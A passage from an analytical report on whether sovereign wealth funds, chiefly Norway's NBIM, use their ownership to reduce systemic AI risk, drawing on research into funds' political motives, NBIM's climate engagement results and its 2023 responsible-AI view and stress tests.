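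Principle 21 describes funds' ownership rights as "a fundamental element of their equity investments' value." A fund may choose whether to use these rights, but if it does, it should follow its investment policy and protect the financial value of its investments. It should also disclose its general approach to voting, including the main factors that guide it. The commentary recommends that funds explain in advance whether and how they vote, and suggests that they could also make disclosures afterwards, but it does not call for them to publish every vote. If a fund has a seat on a company's board, its director must represent the interests of all shareholders.

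This leaves room for action on systemic AI risk. A universal owner can argue that when it votes for something that costs one developer money, it is protecting the financial value of its other investments. If the fund also wanted to prevent deaths that would barely affect share prices, it would have to disclose this as a non-financial aim. The commentary allows such aims, and names Kuwait, New Zealand and Norway among the countries whose funds exclude some investments for reasons such as sanctions, ethics or religion.

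Evidence that funds comply with the code comes mostly from the funds themselves. Full members of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF), which grew out of the 2008 working group, publish self-assessments. The forum asks members to revise these every three years, and its secretariat checks that they complete them. According to IFSWF's *Self-Assessment FAQs*, there is no external oversight, although some members have a third party audit their assessment. The forum does not score the funds, because it believes there is no single right way to implement the code.

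IFSWF's *Our members* includes the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, Mubadala, the Qatar Investment Authority, the Kuwait Investment Authority and Singapore's GIC. It does not include PIF, MGX, Norway's fund or Temasek, Singapore's state investment company. Norway's fund publishes its holdings and votes, so absence from the list is not evidence of secrecy. But a state can have one fund in the forum and buy its AI stakes through one outside it, as Abu Dhabi can with Mubadala and MGX.

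Udaibir Saran Das, an adviser to the forum giving a personal view, defends the code as a bargain in which funds accept standards and gain access to foreign markets. In *Understanding the Santiago Principles*, Das concedes that precise measures of compliance are not public, but argues that the funds' improved access suggests they have really adopted the code. That access is some evidence that host governments trust the funds, but a government that wants its AI industry to grow quickly may be most comfortable with foreign owners who never ask about safety.

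### What have economists found in the funds' deals?

A fund's real purpose may differ from its stated one, so economists have looked for political motives in what funds buy. Bernstein and colleagues studied 2,662 acquisitions, private equity investments and negotiated purchases of minority stakes made by 29 funds between 1984 and 2007. Such deals are more like today's direct stakes in AI developers than index holdings are. Funds with politicians involved in their management made 45 percent of their deals at home, compared with 31 percent for other funds. When the researchers gave larger deals more weight and accounted for the use of outside managers, the gap grew to 41 percentage points.

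Funds with politicians involved tended to buy in sectors where shares were already expensive relative to earnings. Over the following year, that ratio changed by about 4 percentage points less favourably in those sectors than in the sectors other funds chose. Bernstein and colleagues think these funds were chasing trends and overpaying. The results don't fit the more favourable explanation that politicians notice promising local companies private investors have missed, because those investments should do well. State funds could also overpay when they buy into an AI boom.

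But Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show that the politicians caused the difference. A government may create a fund to develop its economy and put ministers on the board for the same reason. Funds that managed the government's physical assets made 59 percent of their deals at home, compared with 11 percent for funds that invested oil revenue, so a fund's purpose makes a large difference too. Only seven of the 29 funds had politicians involved, and the information on who ran them comes from 2008, after all of the deals. The link between politicians' involvement and poor performance was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a measure based on companies' profits instead of share prices. Norway's fund was not in the sample because it had traditionally avoided private equity.

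*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) compares how share prices reacted to 1,018 purchases by sovereign funds between 1980 and 2012 with how they reacted to 5,975 purchases by private financial investors. A company's share price usually rises when a large investor buys in, partly because other shareholders expect closer supervision of its managers. After adjustment for market movements, prices rose by an average of 0.84 percent when a sovereign fund bought and 4.82 percent when a private investor did. Most of the gap arose because the two groups bought into different kinds of companies, but a discount of 1.31 percentage points remained after adjustment for this and for differences between the deals.

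A fund might cause a discount by imposing its government's agenda on the company, or by staying uninvolved for fear of looking political and so leaving bad managers alone. Bortolotti and colleagues tested these explanations by looking at the size of the stakes. A fund that buys a large stake or takes a board seat is more involved and has more power, so the discount should be smaller in those cases if passivity is the problem and larger if political interference is.

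The results supported the political explanation. The discount was larger when highly politicised funds bought large or controlling stakes, and board seats also had a negative effect. Over the next three years, the companies' profitability and sales growth fell compared with those of companies that private investors had bought into. But Norway's investments had no such effects, according to the University at Buffalo (2015). Fotak concluded that governments should judge sovereign funds individually.

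A discount in the share price shows what other investors expect, and they may be wrong about a particular fund. The later fall in profitability is harder to explain as investor prejudice, but it doesn't show the fund's motive either. If a fund made an AI developer pay for safety measures that mainly protected the public, the developer's share price and profits might fall too. This kind of study therefore can't show whether the owner is a state building up its industry or a universal owner protecting the rest of the economy.

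Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss (2019) found in *Taming Leviathan* that funds from autocratic countries could reduce the discount by appearing passive, for example by buying small stakes and not taking control, while funds from democracies reduced it by appearing active. If investors in AI companies react the same way, Norway's fund can challenge a board with less risk to its investment than a Gulf fund can.

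*Bilateral political relations and sovereign wealth fund investment* (Knill, Lee and Mauck, 2012) found that funds tended to invest in countries that had weaker political relations with the funds' own states than the countries where they did not invest. Relations mattered less for how much they invested. Earlier research had suggested that companies investing abroad prefer countries with stronger relations, so Knill and colleagues concluded that funds act at least partly for non-financial reasons. *Determinants of Sovereign Wealth Fund Investment in Private Equity* (Johan, Knill and Mauck, 2011) found a similar pattern in private equity, which is the usual way to invest in an unlisted AI developer.

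Knill and colleagues' result is compatible with two motives. A state may be using investment to improve a poor relationship, or its fund may be interested only in returns and buy American technology shares because it expects them to do well, however badly its government gets on with Washington. One way to separate these motives is to see whether private investors make the same choices. *Are Sovereign Wealth Funds' Investments Politically Biased?*, an OECD working paper, compared sovereign funds with mutual funds and found no great difference between their investment decisions.

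Campaign finance offers more direct evidence of political motives. *Sovereign wealth fund investments and the US political process* (Calluzzo, Dong and Godsell, 2017) found that sovereign funds were attracted to American companies that contribute to political campaigns, and that these companies contributed more after a fund invested. This could mean that funds look for companies with political influence, but it does not show that the funds asked for the extra contributions.

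None of these studies covers the AI boom, and the newer research mostly measures how much money has gone into AI. Bloomberg's *Sovereign Funds Push Into Tech as Assets Swell to $15 Trillion* (2026) cites an estimate by the data firm Global SWF that state-owned investors put $66 billion into AI and digitalisation in 2025. Mubadala invested $12.9 billion of this and the Kuwait Investment Authority $6 billion.

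A study by IE University in Spain, covering the 18 months to December 2025, links this spending to national strategy. George's Reuters report, *Geopolitical shifts drive sovereign funds towards national priorities, study finds* (July 2026), quotes the study's editor, Javier Capapé, as saying that governments increasingly use the funds "to deploy national strategies." But IFSWF's annual review, *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), suggests that market forces also influence where the money goes. It describes geopolitical tension pushing capital towards a few trusted countries while the AI boom draws it towards a single group of technologies.

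Private investors have also put enormous sums into AI, so the size of state funds' investments is weak evidence about their motives. A better test would compare the financial terms that state and private investors accept in the same funding rounds. If state funds accepted worse terms than private investors when the developer promised a data centre or access to technology, they would be paying for something other than returns.

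### Would national strategy favour caution or speed?

Even a fund that does what its government wants might act on AI risk, because the government may want AI to be safe. A state can't move its people, hospitals or power grid to another country the way a fund can move its investments. A small country without a leading AI developer may also have little to gain from a race to develop AI and a good deal to lose from an accident. A government that uses AI in its own ministries has a direct interest in models that are hard to hack and do what their operators intend.

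This motive could be strong. In the earlier example, a catastrophe cost the state $480 billion in share value and tax revenue. Suppose the state also values the harm to its residents at $500 billion, for a total loss of $980 billion. A risky release would earn its fund $7.5 billion and bring the country another $20 billion. The state should oppose the release if it would raise the probability of catastrophe by more than 2.8 percentage points. In the same example, an index fund that considered only its shares would accept an increase of up to 4.2 points. The state could therefore be the more cautious owner, despite its national ambitions.

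Competition with another state can reverse this. Suppose that holding back would cost the state the $20 billion and also let a rival country take the lead, which would cost it another $20 billion. Caution would then cost $47.5 billion in total, including the fund's own lost gain, and the threshold would rise to 4.8 percent. If the rival's developer would take a similar risk anyway, holding back would remove only half of the danger, and the threshold would double to about 9.7 percent. Officials who expect AI to decide a future war might accept a much greater risk.

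Two states that reason in this way may both accept a danger that each would make sacrifices to avoid. They could then have good reason to negotiate common safety rules while telling their funds to invest as fast as possible, since restraint by one fund would mostly help the other side. So a fund's rapid investment does not prove that its government is indifferent to the danger.

### Which signs would separate the motives?

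The easiest sign of state influence to check is who chairs the fund. A chair who is a minister, a royal or a security official can bring the state's aims directly into the fund's decisions. But the chair's position doesn't show what those aims are. A national security adviser, for example, may want an advantage over rival states but also understand better than most bankers what an AI-assisted cyberattack could do.

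The fund's other purchases alongside its shares are stronger evidence of a national strategy. An investor that wants only a share of AI profits doesn't need data centres in its own country. If the fund, or another company owned by the same state, also buys chips and builds data centres for use at home, national capacity is probably part of the purpose. The case is stronger still if the same negotiations produced both the investment and a promise of chips or computing capacity.

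Outsiders can use a fund's published votes to check whether its conduct matches its statements. NBIM's votes, for example, show whether it supports requests for safety measures and how it treats different companies. An owner concerned about the whole economy should want similar precautions from every developer that poses a similar danger. If a fund demanded them from foreign developers but not from one that its own state was trying to build up, national advantage would be the more likely motive. A fund that publishes no votes might be hiding such a pattern or just avoiding political trouble. An unlisted developer may have no public votes to examine.

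The most convincing sign that a fund acts on AI risk would be that it gave up something it wanted for the sake of safety. It might accept a lower return, or wait longer for a data centre while the developer tested its security. Endorsing safe AI in a speech requires no such sacrifice. These sacrifices could be hard to detect from a fund's accounts, however. When Bernstein and colleagues wrote in 2013, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority's recent reports gave its overall returns only over 20 and 30 years, which would not reveal the cost of one cautious decision. The terms of a deal would be clearer evidence, particularly if they let the developer postpone a model for safety reasons without paying a penalty.

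## Did these funds reduce climate risk, the systemic risk they have worked on longest?

Climate change offers the best available test of universal ownership, because state-backed funds have worked on it for years and published some of their results. Most of the climate damage a company does falls on others, as would most of the damage from an AI catastrophe. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) first discussed climate with a company in 2006 and published its first climate expectations in 2009, according to its *2030 climate action plan*. The record since then suggests that funds can get companies to promise and disclose more. There is much less evidence that funds have reduced emissions, and many have recently become less active on climate.

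### A goal in the mandate

NBIM works under an explicit climate goal that dates back to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Strengthening climate risk efforts in the Government Pension Fund Global* (2022). The ministry proposed that NBIM base its work as a responsible owner on a long-term goal that the companies it holds align their activities with global net zero emissions, in accordance with the Paris Agreement. Net zero means that people add no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than they remove. The Paris Agreement is the 2015 treaty in which governments agreed to limit global warming.

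The ministry's reasoning was close to universal ownership theory. It argued that the fund, as a long-term global investor, had a financial interest in companies cutting their emissions and in an orderly transition. But the finance minister, Trygve Slagsvold Vedum, said that the fund "is not a climate policy tool", and the ministry left the fund's financial objective and benchmark index unchanged. OMFIF's *Norway’s sovereign fund still behind on climate* (2023) criticised parliament for setting no emissions target for the portfolio or the index. The clause therefore sets out what NBIM should ask of companies, but doesn't require NBIM to reduce its holdings in companies that refuse.

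There appears to be no equivalent goal for AI. The English summary of the Norwegian Government's 2026 white paper on the fund doesn't mention AI. In it, the government rejects using the fund for any purpose except long-term saving. That wouldn't rule out an AI goal, since the government also rejects using the fund for climate policy and still has a climate goal for it. The government would have to argue, as it did for climate, that an AI goal served the fund's returns.

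Norges Bank Investment Management recorded 422 company meetings in 2025 at which climate came up. Its published table has 21 categories for governance and sustainability topics, including ocean sustainability, which came up four times, but none for AI.

### Did the dialogues change companies?

The main tool of Norges Bank Investment Management's (NBIM) climate plan for 2022–25 was the net zero dialogue, a series of talks with a high-emitting company about how it would reach net zero by 2050. NBIM's *2025 Climate Action Plan Close Out* (2025) tried to measure whether these talks worked. NBIM used ten large language models to analyse notes from 31,971 company meetings between 2015 and 2024. Climate came up in 7 percent of meetings in 2015 and in more than 30 percent in 2021. The figure for 2024 is almost 30 percent in NBIM's annual report, but only "over 20 percent" in the study's conclusion.

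NBIM's staff also graded their progress on 867 objectives. They recorded at least partial success on 83 percent of those that only involved telling a company what NBIM expected. Of the objectives that sought a new policy or target at the company, 22 percent were at least partial successes and another 40 percent were too recent to judge.

NBIM's main test covered 59 companies that had no credible net zero target when their dialogue began. By May 2025, ten of them (17 percent) had set a science-based target, which broadly means one consistent with the emission cuts that climate scientists call for. NBIM matched each company with one it had not engaged, in the same country and industry and with similar size and emissions. Four of these matched companies (7 percent) set a target. The numbers are small enough that, if the dialogues had no effect, at least ten of the 14 targets would still fall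 in the engaged group by chance about 8 percent of the time.

The second control group consisted of companies whose emissions fell just short of NBIM's threshold for engagement. Here the result depends heavily on the starting date:

| Group | Companies | Share that set a target by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged by NBIM | 59 | 17 percent |
| Matched on country, industry, size and emissions | 59 | 7 percent |
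| Just below the threshold, counted from October 2021 | 55 | 16 percent |
| Just below the threshold, counted from January 2023 | 48 | 4 percent |
| Just below the threshold, counted from April 2023 | 46 | 2 percent |

Counting from October 2021 favors the control group, because most of the engaged companies had less time than that. But counting from April 2023 favors NBIM. Nine of the 55 companies set targets before that date without any dialogue with NBIM, and the later count leaves them out. Yet 26 of the engaged companies had started their dialogues by the end of 2022, and the count includes any targets they set in those early months. The true difference is probably between 1 and 15 percentage points, which is too wide a range to learn much from.

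Other pressures make the cause harder to identify. According to Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), net zero targets spread rapidly among companies with support from national pledges, major investors and several international initiatives. Climate Action 100+, the largest coalition of investors pressing companies on climate, was also engaging 17 percent of NBIM's 59 companies, compared with 7 percent of the matched companies. NBIM's example of success is a North American steel producer that announced a net zero target a few days before a scheduled meeting. NBIM's request may have prompted the announcement, or the company may have been preparing it anyway. NBIM acknowledges that it can't prove causation.

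Setting a target does not in itself cut emissions, and most of a company's current managers will have left by the time a 2050 net-zero target falls due. NBIM also tried to compare emissions, but for about half of the companies it engaged, it had only one year of data from after the dialogue began, so it drew no firm conclusion.

The figures for the whole portfolio don't show whether the fund reduced climate risk either. Norges Bank Investment Management's *2025 climate action plan close out*, a review of the plan, reports that financed emissions, the part of companies' emissions that NBIM attributes to its own investments, fell by 5 percent between 2022 and 2024. Emissions relative to companies' revenue fell by 11 percent. NBIM attributes both declines largely to the growth of its technology investments relative to those in higher-emitting sectors. A boom in technology shares can therefore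 improve a fund's emissions figures even if no company cuts its emissions.

From 2022 to July 2025, the share of financed emissions covered by science-based targets rose from 57 to 76 percent. European Pensions' *NBIM ‘aiming to be a leader’ in managing climate change risks* reports a share of 73 percent in the full-year figures. Yet when NBIM projected its companies' emissions, including their targets, it found the portfolio consistent with 2.52°C of warming. Global emissions kept rising, and NBIM found that the fund's exposure to future climate risk had gone up, though the dialogues may have slowed the increase.

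### Do other studies find an effect?

Derrien, Garel and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Risk Engagements*, studied the climate dialogues of one of the world's largest institutional investors. They found only a modest fall in companies' emissions intensity (emissions per unit of sales), which can fall even while total emissions grow. The clearer effect was that companies became more likely to adopt science-based targets and publish climate information after a dialogue. ECGI's *Can shareholder engagement drive meaningful corporate climate action* puts the increase in target adoption at 4.4 percentage points over two years, from a base of 8 percent. That is about one extra target for every 23 companies engaged, compared with one for every ten in NBIM's matched comparison.

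Earlier research looked at who owned companies rather than what owners said to them. Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2019), in *Do Institutional Investors Drive Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found across 41 countries that companies with more institutional ownership had better environmental and social performance. Further tests suggested that the investors were part of the cause. The improvement came from investors based in countries where people widely considered these issues important. If the same holds for AI, a fund's conduct may depend on how people in its home country view the danger, as well as on how diversified the fund is.

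Azar, Duro and colleagues (2021), in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World*, found that the more of a company BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street owned, the less it emitted in later years. This evidence bears more directly on climate risk, but those three are private managers, not sovereign wealth funds or public pension funds. The association could also arise if they happened to own more of the companies that were going to cut emissions anyway.

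### When dialogue fails

A fund that takes a risk seriously should act when a company refuses to change. During the 2022–25 plan, NBIM voted against directors at 69 companies because of how they managed climate risk. It also filed seven shareholder proposals and took three of them to a vote. These actions go beyond what we would expect from the free-rider argument. NBIM also sold its shares in 44 companies because of climate and other environmental risks. But by October 2025 it had not excluded any company under the climate criterion in its ethical guidelines.

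The Norwegian environmental group Future in Our Hands argues that NBIM has since retreated. Reuters (2026) reports that the group examined 23 votes in 2025 at 12 companies expanding oil and gas production. NBIM signalled disapproval of management in only three of them, by opposing the re-election of directors at Petrobras, ExxonMobil and Chevron. The group also accused NBIM of siding with BP's board three times at the company's annual meeting in April 2026, when a majority or a large minority of investors wanted better disclosure and oversight.

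NBIM answered that voting is only one of its tools and that it also talks directly to the largest emitters. It opposes proposals that it considers too prescriptive about a company's strategy, which it considers the job of the board and management. An advocacy group chose the 23 votes, and a vote for management is not always a vote against climate action. But outsiders can't check what NBIM achieves in private. Derrien and colleagues found that climate dialogues went together with more voting support for management, which could mean either that companies had earned that support or that talks had replaced votes against management.

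Other evidence supports the critics. NBIM supported 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 the year before, according to IPE (2026). The think tank Carbon Tracker found that NBIM's advanced analysis of climate risk had not yet led to matching changes in its investments, as fundsforNGOs' *New Report Questions Norway Oil Fund’s Response to Climate and Nature Risks* (2026) reports. While NBIM backed BP, two other diversified public investors, CalPERS and the California teachers' pension fund CalSTRS, announced their opposition to the company, according to Verney and Gambetta's *NBIM backs BP as pressure builds ahead of AGM* (2026).

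The Norwegian state has gone further in protecting its own oil company, Equinor. The trade ministry, not the GPFG, holds the state's controlling stake. In 2025 three investors asked Equinor's board to explain how its plan to produce more oil and gas fitted the state's own expectation that it act in line with the Paris Agreement. ACCR's *Not stewardship but abdication* (2025) reports that the ministry used its votes to block the request, although 19 percent of other shareholders' votes supported it. ACCR was one of the three investors, so it had an interest in the outcome. But the case fits the national-strategy theory well. Norway asks foreign companies for climate plans through its fund while shielding the company that brings it oil revenue. A state with a national AI developer could easily protect that company in the same way.

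### What became of the One Planet group?

Sovereign funds have also tried to work on climate as a group. In December 2017, a few of them, including Norway's and several from the Gulf, formed the One Planet Sovereign Wealth Funds network (OPSWF). The following year it published a framework of principles, one of which concerns how members act as owners. By October 2025 the network had 50 members, including private investment firms, which together owned or managed more than $48 trillion.

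As the network grew, its aims became vaguer. OPSWF (2022) described large pools of capital as critical to decarbonising the energy system fast enough to meet the aims of the Paris Agreement. OPSWF (2024) still listed mobilising capital to implement the agreement among its objectives. OPSWF's *Framework Companion Document 2025* (2025) refers instead to capital for "energy systems' evolution" and treats Paris and net zero as benchmarks that members may consider. The network describes itself as a neutral forum that neither lobbies nor coordinates its members' investments. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Participation in organisations and initiatives* does not include the network in its list of memberships for 2025.

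OPSWF now has a working group on AI. It covers using AI to make investment decisions, helping companies waste less, and supplying data centres with energy, but not harm done by AI systems.

Members' own answers also suggest that they are using their ownership less to influence companies on climate. IFSWF's *Hidden Currents* (2026) surveyed 31 members of IFSWF and OPSWF. The share that engaged with companies on climate, including by voting, fell from 68 percent in 2023 to 59 percent in 2024 and 36 percent in 2025. The share with a formal net zero target reached a record 19 percent, while the share with no plans to adopt one reached a record 36 percent. With so few respondents, a change of eight funds accounts for most of the latest drop in engagement, and IFSWF also altered some of the answer options between surveys. Funds still saw reasons to consider climate, with 74 percent citing better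 long-term returns. But they increasingly addressed it when choosing investments and external managers, which protects a portfolio but does less to change companies.

Public pension funds have become more cautious too. CPP Investments, which invests for the Canada Pension Plan, once committed its portfolio to net zero by 2050. In a later statement, it still calls net zero a critical ambition for many countries and companies, but it cites recent legal developments in Canada and objects to pressure for standardised metrics and interim targets. Derrien and colleagues link the decline in climate dialogues at the investor they studied to the political backlash against environmental and social investing. The decline was steepest in industries where climate mattered least to profits. A fund's concern for the whole economy may therefore be weakest at companies that can harm others without harming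 themselves, which is where the theory most depends on that concern.

### Would AI be easier or harder?

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whichever company emits it, so NBIM could rank its holdings by emissions and concentrate on those responsible for 70 percent of its financed emissions. AI risk has no common unit like this. A developer's scores on tests of hacking or biology can't be added up into a probability of catastrophe, so an owner can't easily say which developer is most dangerous or whether a precaution has worked. But funds acted on climate without knowing how much damage to expect. NBIM estimated the possible loss at 2 to 10 percent of its share portfolio with one approach and 19 percent of its American shares with another.

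The Paris Agreement also gave Norway's ministry a goal that governments had already endorsed, so it was easier to present the clause as more than Norwegian foreign policy. No treaty sets a comparable limit on catastrophic risk from AI. A fund that asked a developer to delay a model would have to choose its own standard, and a government that wanted the model released could call that choice political.

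The broadest climate progress NBIM can point to is on common disclosure rules. It promoted an international standard for reporting climate risks in 18 jurisdictions, and all of them have adopted matching requirements or committed to do so, though NBIM was one of many that wanted the standard. AI developers face no safety reporting standard with similar reach. NBIM belongs to an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability, so it has at least one place to argue for such a standard.

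NBIM's own rules otherwise limit its influence over governments. It considers government policy the most important factor in meeting climate goals, yet it doesn't approach foreign governments or members of parliament. It answers public consultations and meets regulators, but it won't join coalitions aimed mainly at policymakers or coordinate its votes with other investors. For AI, these rules would limit its ability to pursue the two remedies that best address the free-rider problem, regulation and joint action by shareholders.

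Funds would have fewer companies to engage on AI risk than on climate. NBIM's net zero dialogues covered 252 companies in ten industries, whereas a handful of developers build the most capable AI models, and the fund already owns shares in several of them. A few specialists could follow all of these developers closely. But technology companies were the least responsive in NBIM's climate work. Staff recorded success on 29 percent of their objectives in that sector, compared with 54 to 68 percent in most others. Founders' control of some AI companies would make those companies even harder to influence.

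The greatest difference between climate risk and AI risk is time. Emissions accumulate over decades, so a company that responds after ten years of meetings still prevents some warming, but a single AI release could do irreversible damage before a fund's second meeting with the board. NBIM's dialogues with the 59 companies had lasted 783 days on average when it measured the results, and most of those companies still had no target. NBIM first spoke to a company about climate sixteen years before its own mandate included a net zero clause. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* were judging dangers about five years ahead.

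## What does Norway's fund treat as AI risk, and what does it ask of companies?

NBIM, which manages Norway's fund, has asked companies since 2023 to control the risks their AI systems pose to society. Its requests are general, and it has published little about how companies responded. It has been far more specific about an AI market correction, which it estimates could cut the fund's value by about a third.

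### What NBIM asked for in 2023

Norges Bank Investment Management published its view on responsible AI on 15 August 2023. Its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, wrote it with Carine Smith Ihenacho, the chief governance and compliance officer, and the corporate governance team. Tangen and Ihenacho expected AI to bring great opportunities but also "severe and uncharted risks" for companies and the people their activities affect. Their examples of harm to society included threats to privacy, security and personal freedom, and large-scale misinformation or manipulation. They argued that comprehensive regulation would benefit a long-term, diversified investor, because clear safety standards and liability rules would reduce harm and make markets more predictable.

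This is close to the reasoning of a universal owner, which also holds shares in the companies that an AI developer might harm. Tangen and Ihenacho added that many experts and companies saw an international oversight body as a suitable solution. They did not call for one themselves, but they encouraged companies, especially those that own or develop AI systems, to deal openly and constructively with regulators.

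NBIM's requests to companies start with the board, which it holds accountable for how the company develops and uses AI. It expects directors to weigh the competitive benefits of a new technology against its risks, including risks to wider society, and to have enough expertise to do so. It also expects them to oversee an AI policy in line with international guidelines such as the OECD's AI Principles. This gives shareholders someone to question about severe harm. If a developer released a model that had failed its safety tests, for example, NBIM could ask the directors what they had known and vote against their re-election.

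Under transparency and explainability, Tangen and Ihenacho want companies to be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their AI systems, and how the systems align with human values and intent. They concede that this gets harder as models become more complex. They also want companies to give trusted third parties, such as auditors or regulators, enough information to verify a system and assess its risks. For the most serious dangers, this may be more useful than public disclosure, because a developer can show an inspector details that would be unsafe to publish, such as how its model might help someone make a weapon.

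The fund's requests on risk management are the most relevant to severe harm. It asks companies to evaluate an AI system's limitations and the possible consequences if it fails, and to ensure effective human oversight and control. It asks for additional controls on systems that could pose "particularly severe risks to people, society or business outcomes". It also wants outsiders to verify AI systems and companies' risk management procedures, with regular audits. Tangen and Ihenacho say that every company that uses AI has some responsibility, but they place a particular responsibility on those that develop or own AI systems.

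Suppose a company's tests suggest that its new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. If the company followed NBIM's view, its directors would know about the result, the model would have extra controls, and an independent auditor would check them. But NBIM doesn't specify which controls would be sufficient, so the company could add a filter that blocks some questions about viruses, have the filter audited, and release the model on schedule.

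The view contains no capability thresholds, meaning test results at which a developer commits itself to stronger safeguards, and no conditions for pausing training or delaying a release. It also doesn't mention the possibility that an AI system might escape its operators' control, though the request for human oversight partly covers this. On climate, NBIM asks companies to reach net zero by 2050, so outsiders can check whether a company has set a target, but they have no comparable way to tell whether an AI developer has met NBIM's requests.

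Some of these gaps were understandable in August 2023, the month before Anthropic published its first policy based on capability thresholds. Several leading developers have since adopted such policies, so NBIM could now ask a company what its thresholds are, who decides whether a model has crossed one, and what happens then.

### An opinion, with a part that became a formal expectation

The title "view" affects how much weight the document carries. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2024* describes its views as "point-in-time opinions" on topical issues, while its expectation documents form the basis of its dialogue with companies. Its *Expectation documents* listed eight topics in June 2026, ranging from tax and corruption to climate, nature and the treatment of children, workers and consumers, but none specifically on AI.

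However, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) makes some of its AI requests in a separate document, *Consumer interests*. In a version that appears to predate a 2024 update, NBIM asks companies for human oversight and control of AI, and for additional controls on AI that could pose particularly severe risks to people or society. It also expects them to reduce the risk of foreseeable misuse of their products, including by third parties. NBIM's formal expectations would therefore probably cover a developer whose model helped criminals attack a hospital.

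That version omits the request for independent verification and regular audits, as well as the particular responsibility of developers. These are two of the most useful parts of the 2023 view for reducing systemic AI risk. Consumer protection is also an awkward place for the subject, because most victims of a catastrophe would never have bought anything from the developer.

Tangen and Ihenacho expected NBIM's approach to AI to "evolve over time". The August 2023 text was still on NBIM's website in July 2026, and NBIM does not appear to have published a newer view.

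### What became of the dialogue with companies?

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) was active on AI at first. AI came up in 631 of its company meetings in 2023, up from 177 in 2022 and 120 in 2020, according to its *Responsible investment 2023*. NBIM sent its view on AI to the boards of 60 of its largest companies. It joined the OECD's expert group on AI risk and took part in a World Economic Forum project on how investors should oversee AI. It chose three priorities for its talks with companies: harm to children online, AI in healthcare, and how boards oversee AI at companies that develop it.

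The 631 meetings are weak evidence of work on safety, because NBIM was also enthusiastic about AI. In 2023, Tangen called for every company to use it. *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (King, 2026) reports that NBIM has pursued a 20 percent increase in productivity through AI, a goal Tangen set three years earlier. A meeting about a retailer's chatbot plans would have counted towards the 631 just as one about a developer's safety tests would.

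NBIM also held dialogues devoted to responsible AI. Its *Thematic dialogues 2024* lists two under way that year, one with 15 technology and consumer companies and one with 11 healthcare companies. Some of the technology companies played a key role in developing AI models. In both dialogues, NBIM planned to explain its view, learn how the companies governed AI and managed its risks, and encourage them to look for and reduce risks to business, people and society. The document doesn't name the companies or describe any changes they made.

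Those aims are modest compared with NBIM's own climate work. In that work, staff succeeded far more often at telling companies what NBIM expected than at getting them to adopt a new policy or target. The AI dialogues consisted largely of explaining, learning and encouraging, most of which NBIM could complete even if no developer changed its plans.

In August 2024, Ihenacho said that boards needed to build up a lot of competence on AI (Cyprus Mail, *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway's wealth fund says*, 2024). She wanted directors as a group to understand how their company used AI and to be able to answer questions such as "Are we high risk or low risk?" and "Where does AI meet customers?", but she didn't think every board needed an AI expert. These are sensible questions for a bank or an insurer. The board of an AI developer also needs to know what its most capable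 model could do if someone misused it, and who has the authority to stop a release.

By the following year, NBIM was writing about AI mainly as a tool for its own work. *Responsible investment 2025* describes how AI helps NBIM analyse risk, assess investments and evaluate its talks with companies. Large language models screened every company on its first day in the fund's share portfolio, searching public information for signs of problems such as forced labour, corruption or fraud. If the tools found something, staff received a warning within 24 hours of the investment. NBIM reports that in several cases it sold the shares before other investors reacted. The tools are particularly helpful with small companies in emerging markets, where problems may appear only in local-language news.

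This kind of screening protects the fund from companies that hide misconduct. It is less suited to a leading AI developer, whose dangers already get worldwide news coverage and whose shares may rise while the danger grows. But NBIM also screens companies for governance and sustainability risks before they list their shares. That gave it an opportunity to examine the safety practices of Anthropic and of SpaceX, which owns xAI, before buying shares in either.

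### What can we infer from a table without AI?

NBIM's table of meeting topics for 2025 has no line for AI. It does have one for data privacy, which came up in only 16 meetings, compared with 422 for climate change. We can infer that NBIM did not treat AI as a separate topic for reporting, although it had published a count of 631 AI meetings two years earlier. The missing line does not mean that the number of AI meetings fell to zero.

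AI discussions could be counted in several places in the table. Three lines for "other" environmental, social and governance topics have 592 entries in total. Some AI discussions may also be among the 97 entries for consumer interests, since NBIM's document on that topic contains its formal expectations on AI. The table has 3,235 entries for 1,498 meetings, so a single meeting often counts under more than one topic. NBIM held another 1,700 meetings that aren't in the table because they covered other matters, such as companies' performance and market developments. Given the AI boom, many of those must have included some talk of AI.

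We would learn little about systemic risk even from a separate line for AI, because it could combine questions about catastrophic misuse with questions about biased recruitment software. A better measure would count the meetings in which NBIM asked a developer about severe harm, and record what the developer did afterwards. NBIM could produce this measure by using language models to search its meeting notes for questions about AI safety, as it did for its climate study.

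### The AI risk that NBIM has put a number on

Norges Bank Investment Management has described the financial danger from AI in much more detail. Each year, it estimates how much the fund would lose in a few extreme but plausible scenarios. AI first appeared in these stress tests at the end of 2024. Its *Stress testing* for that year describes a scenario in which regulation, technological setbacks or supply shortages keep AI investments from earning profits. Investors then expect only as much growth as they did before the AI boom, and share prices fall.

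To work out how much the fund would lose in a scenario like this, NBIM first estimates how the scenario would change a few factors that determine share and bond prices. For shares, the main ones are dividend growth and the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safer assets. NBIM bases the size of the changes on past crises, models and judgment. It then estimates how strongly each type of asset in the fund responds to each factor, and adds up the effects.

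A textbook formula shows why share prices can fall so far. If a share will pay a dividend *D* next year, investors demand a yearly return of *r*, and they expect dividends to grow by *g* a year, the share is worth

*D*/(*r* − *g*).

A share with a dividend of 3 kroner, a required return of 7 percent and expected growth of 4 percent is worth 100 kroner. If investors then lower their growth forecast to 3.5 percent and demand a return of 8 percent because shares seem riskier, the price drops to 67 kroner, even though the company hasn't yet cut its dividend. If next year's dividend is also a tenth lower, the price drops to 60 kroner.

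The widely reported 35 percent loss comes from a scenario in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* for 2025. In this scenario, companies' heavy spending on AI fails to deliver the expected productivity gains. The damage spreads beyond AI companies as people who have lost money on shares spend less and lenders become nervous. Central banks respond by cutting interest rates, so the fund's bonds gain value, but not nearly enough to make up for the loss on shares.

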